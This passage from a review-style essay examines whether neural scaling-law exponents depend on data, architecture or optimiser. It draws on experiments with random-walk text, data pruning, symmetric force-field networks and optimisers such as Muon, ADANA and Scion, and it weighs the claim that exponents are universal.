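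The formula also derives a power law from other power laws, as the allometric cascade did for animals. Unlike the cascade, it has only two inputs, both taken from the text. Researchers can measure them without fitting the loss curve they are meant to explain, which is one of the six tests from the animal dispute. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, explains the statistics of text themselves by treating languages as typical products of randomly chosen grammars. Under some modelling assumptions, this accounts for Zipf's law, Heaps' law and the way uncertainty falls with context, though its parameters come from fits to real languages. Neural scaling laws may not require power laws in the data, since *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* reports them for transformers trained on data without power-law correlations.

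## Changing the data, the architecture or the optimiser

Most derivations of the loss exponent, including the quanta model and the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, start from a power law in the data. If such power laws were the only source of power-law learning curves, a network trained on data without them should not have a power-law learning curve. Researchers can test this by training a network on such data, and they can also change its architecture or optimiser and retrain it.

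### Data without a power law

*On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* has the cleanest test of the premise. It places 53,292 links at random between 8,192 points. A walker repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of its current point, and the list of visited points serves as a text with one token per point. Most points have about 13 neighbours, so no token is much more common than the others, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

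Small two-layer transformers learned to predict the next point, and their loss above the floor still fell as a power law. The average exponent was 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. By squared error, a power law fitted the data curves about 24 times better than an exponential, and the size curves about seven times better.

The data result is less surprising than it sounds, because the task amounts to learning a table of transitions. A program that counted the transitions would have a loss above the floor proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of tokens. This is the variance-limited scaling of Bahri and colleagues, which needs no power law in the data. The transformers did worse than counting. The size exponent is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that training finds good solutions more easily in larger networks, but they have not tested this. The exponents also depend on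 the graph. With 1,000 points and 5,000 links, they were 0.67 for size and 0.68 for data.

The experiment counts against the quanta model as a general account of scaling. All the transitions in such a walk are equally common, so a network that needed a fixed number of examples of each should learn them at about the same time. The result does not contradict the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, because only the latest point helps to predict the next one. Under their theory, the exponent then depends on how quickly the network learns short-range patterns. The researchers also argue that token sequences have "no obvious data manifold", which would rule out the geometric derivation. This argument is weaker, because Sharma and Kaplan's manifold lies in a trained network's activations, and nobody measured its dimension in this experiment.

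A second experiment kept the network and training settings the same and made the text gradually more like real language. The simplest text came from a model in which each token depends only on the one before it, and pairs of adjacent tokens appear as often as they do in real web pages.

| Training text | Estimated floor | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from pair frequencies | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
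| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Changing only the text halved the size exponent, which is good evidence that the exponent depends on the data. Nearly all of the change is between the first two rows, and the size exponents in the other three are too uncertain to rank. Token frequencies in the first row follow a power law, as in real text, but the size exponent there is close to that of the random walk. The lower exponent of real text therefore seems to come from dependencies longer than a pair of tokens.

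These exponents also depend on how the networks were trained. In a separate set of runs on real web pages, with different rules for setting starting values and learning rates, the exponents were 0.35 for size and 0.51 for data. Those runs also used longer passages and larger batches, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The compute exponent, which is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum, is almost the same, at 0.21 in those runs and 0.22 in the ones above.

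### Choosing the examples

The derivations usually assume that training examples arrive at random. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) dropped that assumption. In its theory, error falls faster than any power law, perhaps exponentially, as the number of examples kept grows, given a good enough ranking of which examples to discard. In experiments, image classifiers trained on three standard datasets improved faster than a power law.

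Discarding the same share of examples at every dataset size should only shift the curve, so beating a power law requires discarding a larger share as the dataset grows. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) found that methods that score each example and keep the best do badly when they keep 30 per cent or less, and concluded that such methods cannot beat the power law. This does not refute the theory, which assumed a good ranking of examples, but it suggests that such a ranking is hard to find.

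Pruning could also help to separate the derivations. In the quanta model, random sampling gives a data exponent of α/(α + 1). Perfect pruning would keep just enough examples of each skill, so the number of skills learned would grow in proportion to the data and the exponent would rise to α. With α = 0.5 the exponent would rise from 0.33 to 0.5, but with the α of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for language models, it would rise only from 0.077 to 0.083. In both cases the loss would still follow a power law, so if pruning text made the loss fall exponentially with the amount of data, that would count against the quanta model.

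### Building in a symmetry

According to a common view, all sufficiently flexible architectures have the same exponent on a given task, and a better architecture only lowers the prefactor. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, using networks that predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, but some architectures guarantee it.

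Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four architectures for one pass over the same 34 million molecules. The last column of the table is calculated from the compute exponent.

| Network | Geometry built in | Size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Extra compute to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 130-fold |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 55-fold |
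| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 6-fold |

The architectures differ in more than their treatment of symmetry, so the table alone does not isolate the cause. But within eSEN, increasing the detail of the geometric quantities while keeping the rest of the design unchanged also raised the compute exponent.

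Training the network to learn the symmetry did not have the same effect as building it in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network with an added penalty that used five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. Since the copies made training take six times as much compute, the loss for a given amount of compute was about 29 per cent higher.

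These results are hard to reconcile with a derivation that relies on dimension alone. A molecule of n atoms has about 3n coordinates, and rotations account for only three of them. If the exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension d, removing three dimensions multiplies the exponent by d/(d − 3). The 2.4-fold rise in the data exponent would then require d to be about 5, but most molecules have far more coordinates than that. Sharma and Kaplan could reply that the relevant dimension is the one inside the trained network, which architecture might change by more than three. Measuring that dimension in these four networks would test this explanation.

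The theory of Zou and colleagues has a similar difficulty. Its size exponent is the product of a factor for the data and a factor for the architecture's efficiency, but its data exponent depends only on the data. Here the data exponent more than doubled while the data stayed the same. The theory could still hold if a symmetric network treats all rotations of a pattern as one, because pattern frequencies would then depend on the architecture.

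Some evidence points the other way. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that Brehmer and colleagues found a larger size exponent for unconstrained networks on a different task. In the particle-physics experiments of Bahl and colleagues, a plain network had a steeper data exponent than a specialised transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also took eSEN's training settings from earlier work because searching for the best ones needed too much compute, although this would more likely make its exponent too low than too high.

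### Learned features and better optimisers

Training can change the exponent even when the data and architecture stay the same. The derivation from kernel spectra assumes that a network's features stay as they were at the start. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a simplified network whose features adapt. Suppose that with fixed features the loss falls with the number of training steps, t, as t^(−u). If u is below 1, feature learning changes the exponent to

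2u/(1 + u).

With u = 0.1 the exponent rises to 0.18, and with u = 0.5 it rises to 0.67. If u is 1 or more, it does not change. Tasks with u below 1 are hard in the sense that the initial features represent the target poorly, and Bordelon and colleagues think most real datasets are of this kind. The exponent for model size is the same either way. Experiments with networks fitting curves on a circle and classifying images also showed a benefit only on hard tasks.

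The kernel derivation therefore needs a correction for hard tasks. Its basic idea still largely holds, because the improved exponent is a function of u, which depends on the data and the initial kernel.

The evidence on optimisers is weaker. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained models with fixed random features on artificial data whose i-th component had size i^(−(1 + s)). At s ≈ 1, which they took as typical of language, the size exponent was 0.12 with gradient descent (the simplest optimiser), 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW (the usual optimiser for language models) and 0.31 with stand-ins for newer methods such as Muon. Gradient descent learns large components quickly and small ones slowly, whereas the newer methods learn them at more similar speeds. At s = 0.25, where the components differed less in size, the choice of optimiser mattered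 little, with exponents of 0.30 for gradient descent and 0.35 for the best method.

Most of the gap at s = 1 probably comes from stopping gradient descent too soon. The best method in this comparison calculates the ideal weights directly, so the difference between its curve and gradient descent's shows how much training gradient descent had left to do. For the largest model, the loss after 2,000 steps was 86 per cent above the ideal. If this excess was negligible for the smallest model in the fit, which had 1/25 as many features, its growth with model size would lower the slope by about 0.19, the whole measured difference. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that part of the advantage comes from the limited training budget. Real training is limited too, but developers usually train larger models for longer, whereas every model here had the same number of steps.

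In language models, changing the optimiser has had much smaller effects. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports compute exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. To reach the same loss, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW and the modified version 2.01 times less, so the gain was in the prefactor. If Muon's exponent were larger, its advantage should grow with scale, but Ramani and Jain cite work by Wen and colleagues in which the advantage shrank from about 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion.

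One optimiser does seem to gain more at larger scale. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, designed ADANA, which retains past updates for longer as training goes on. They tested it on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to match it, and the ratio increased with model size. This is evidence against a pure change of prefactor, but the implied change of exponent is small. Compute grows 250-fold between their 186-million-parameter model and the largest one, so even if the whole 1.4-fold advantage had built up over that range, ADANA's exponent would be only about 6 per cent larger than AdamW's.

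### Separating the exponent from the prefactor

Detecting such a small change is difficult because changes in the prefactor and the floor can offset a change in the fitted exponent. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained more than 250 language models with five optimisers and first fitted the additive formula to each optimiser separately. For AdamW, the size exponent was 0.49, the prefactor A was 4,966 and the floor was 2.11. For Scion, a relative of Muon, the values were 0.34, 449 and 1.80. Yet for a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the two fitted formulas give similar losses, about 2.4 for AdamW and 2.3 for Scion. Leaving out a single training run could also change the fitted values considerably.

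Much of the instability in A comes from the choice of unit, as MacKay argued about body mass. A is the size of the parameter term for a model with one parameter, but the smallest model in the study had 50 million, so a slight change in slope changes A greatly.

Volkova and colleagues solved the problem by giving every optimiser AdamW's exponents and floor, and fitting only two factors that rescale model size and amount of data. Their formula was more stable and predicted larger runs better. Hemmingsen likewise gave three groups of organisms parallel lines of slope 3/4, although later fits gave the groups different slopes. Fitting a shared exponent is a sensible way to compare prefactors, but it cannot show that the exponents are equal, because it assumes they are.

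### The claim of universal exponents

Liu and Gore make the strongest case for fixed exponents. They propose that current language models form a universality class, a term from physics for systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. On this view, data and architecture affect only the prefactors. With their exponents of 1/3 for parameters and data, halving the reducible loss always takes 64 times the compute.

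Liu and Gore's best evidence comes from training time, which they measure by adding up the learning rate over all steps. When they let the exponent vary for four models of the Pythia family, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The results for Muon also fit their account, since they expect a better optimiser to change only the prefactor. Further support comes from machine translation, where Bansal and colleagues found, according to Wang's review, that the data exponent stayed mostly the same when they changed the architecture or filtered the text.

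The interventions on data are harder to explain. With one small architecture, the size exponent ranged from 0.50 on real text to 0.98 on text generated from pair frequencies. Liu and Gore allow the exponent to depend on the data while a model's predictions are spread over many tokens. This could explain the result, since pair-frequency text is hard to predict. The explanation works less well for the random walk, where about 13 of the 8,192 points can come next, so the predictions should be fairly concentrated. The data exponent there was 0.75, more than twice the predicted 1/3.

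Liu and Gore expect looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers more than once, to keep the current exponents unless the underlying mechanisms change. In a comparison Wang describes, a looped model's loss fell faster with compute than that of an unlooped model with nearly the same number of parameters and the same compute per token. The two models also differed in width and other features, so looping may not be the cause. The force-field networks show larger differences, but they do not use softmax to predict tokens, so they are outside the class Liu and Gore describe.

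The hypothesis is hard to test because Liu and Gore expect other universality classes to exist, so a network with a different exponent could always belong to another class. The claim would be stronger if they could state in advance which changes to a network would move it into a new class. Defenders of a universal 3/4 exponent in animals faced a similar problem whenever they set aside a group with a different slope.

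Liu and Gore do make one prediction that would be easier to check. They argue that the number of training steps limits pretraining more than the amount of unique text, so reusing a large and varied enough dataset should lower the loss further. Cagnetta and colleagues instead predict that the loss will level off at a value set by the dataset's size. Repeating their experiments with larger models and datasets, varying the number of passes and the amount of unique text separately, would show which limit applies to current models.
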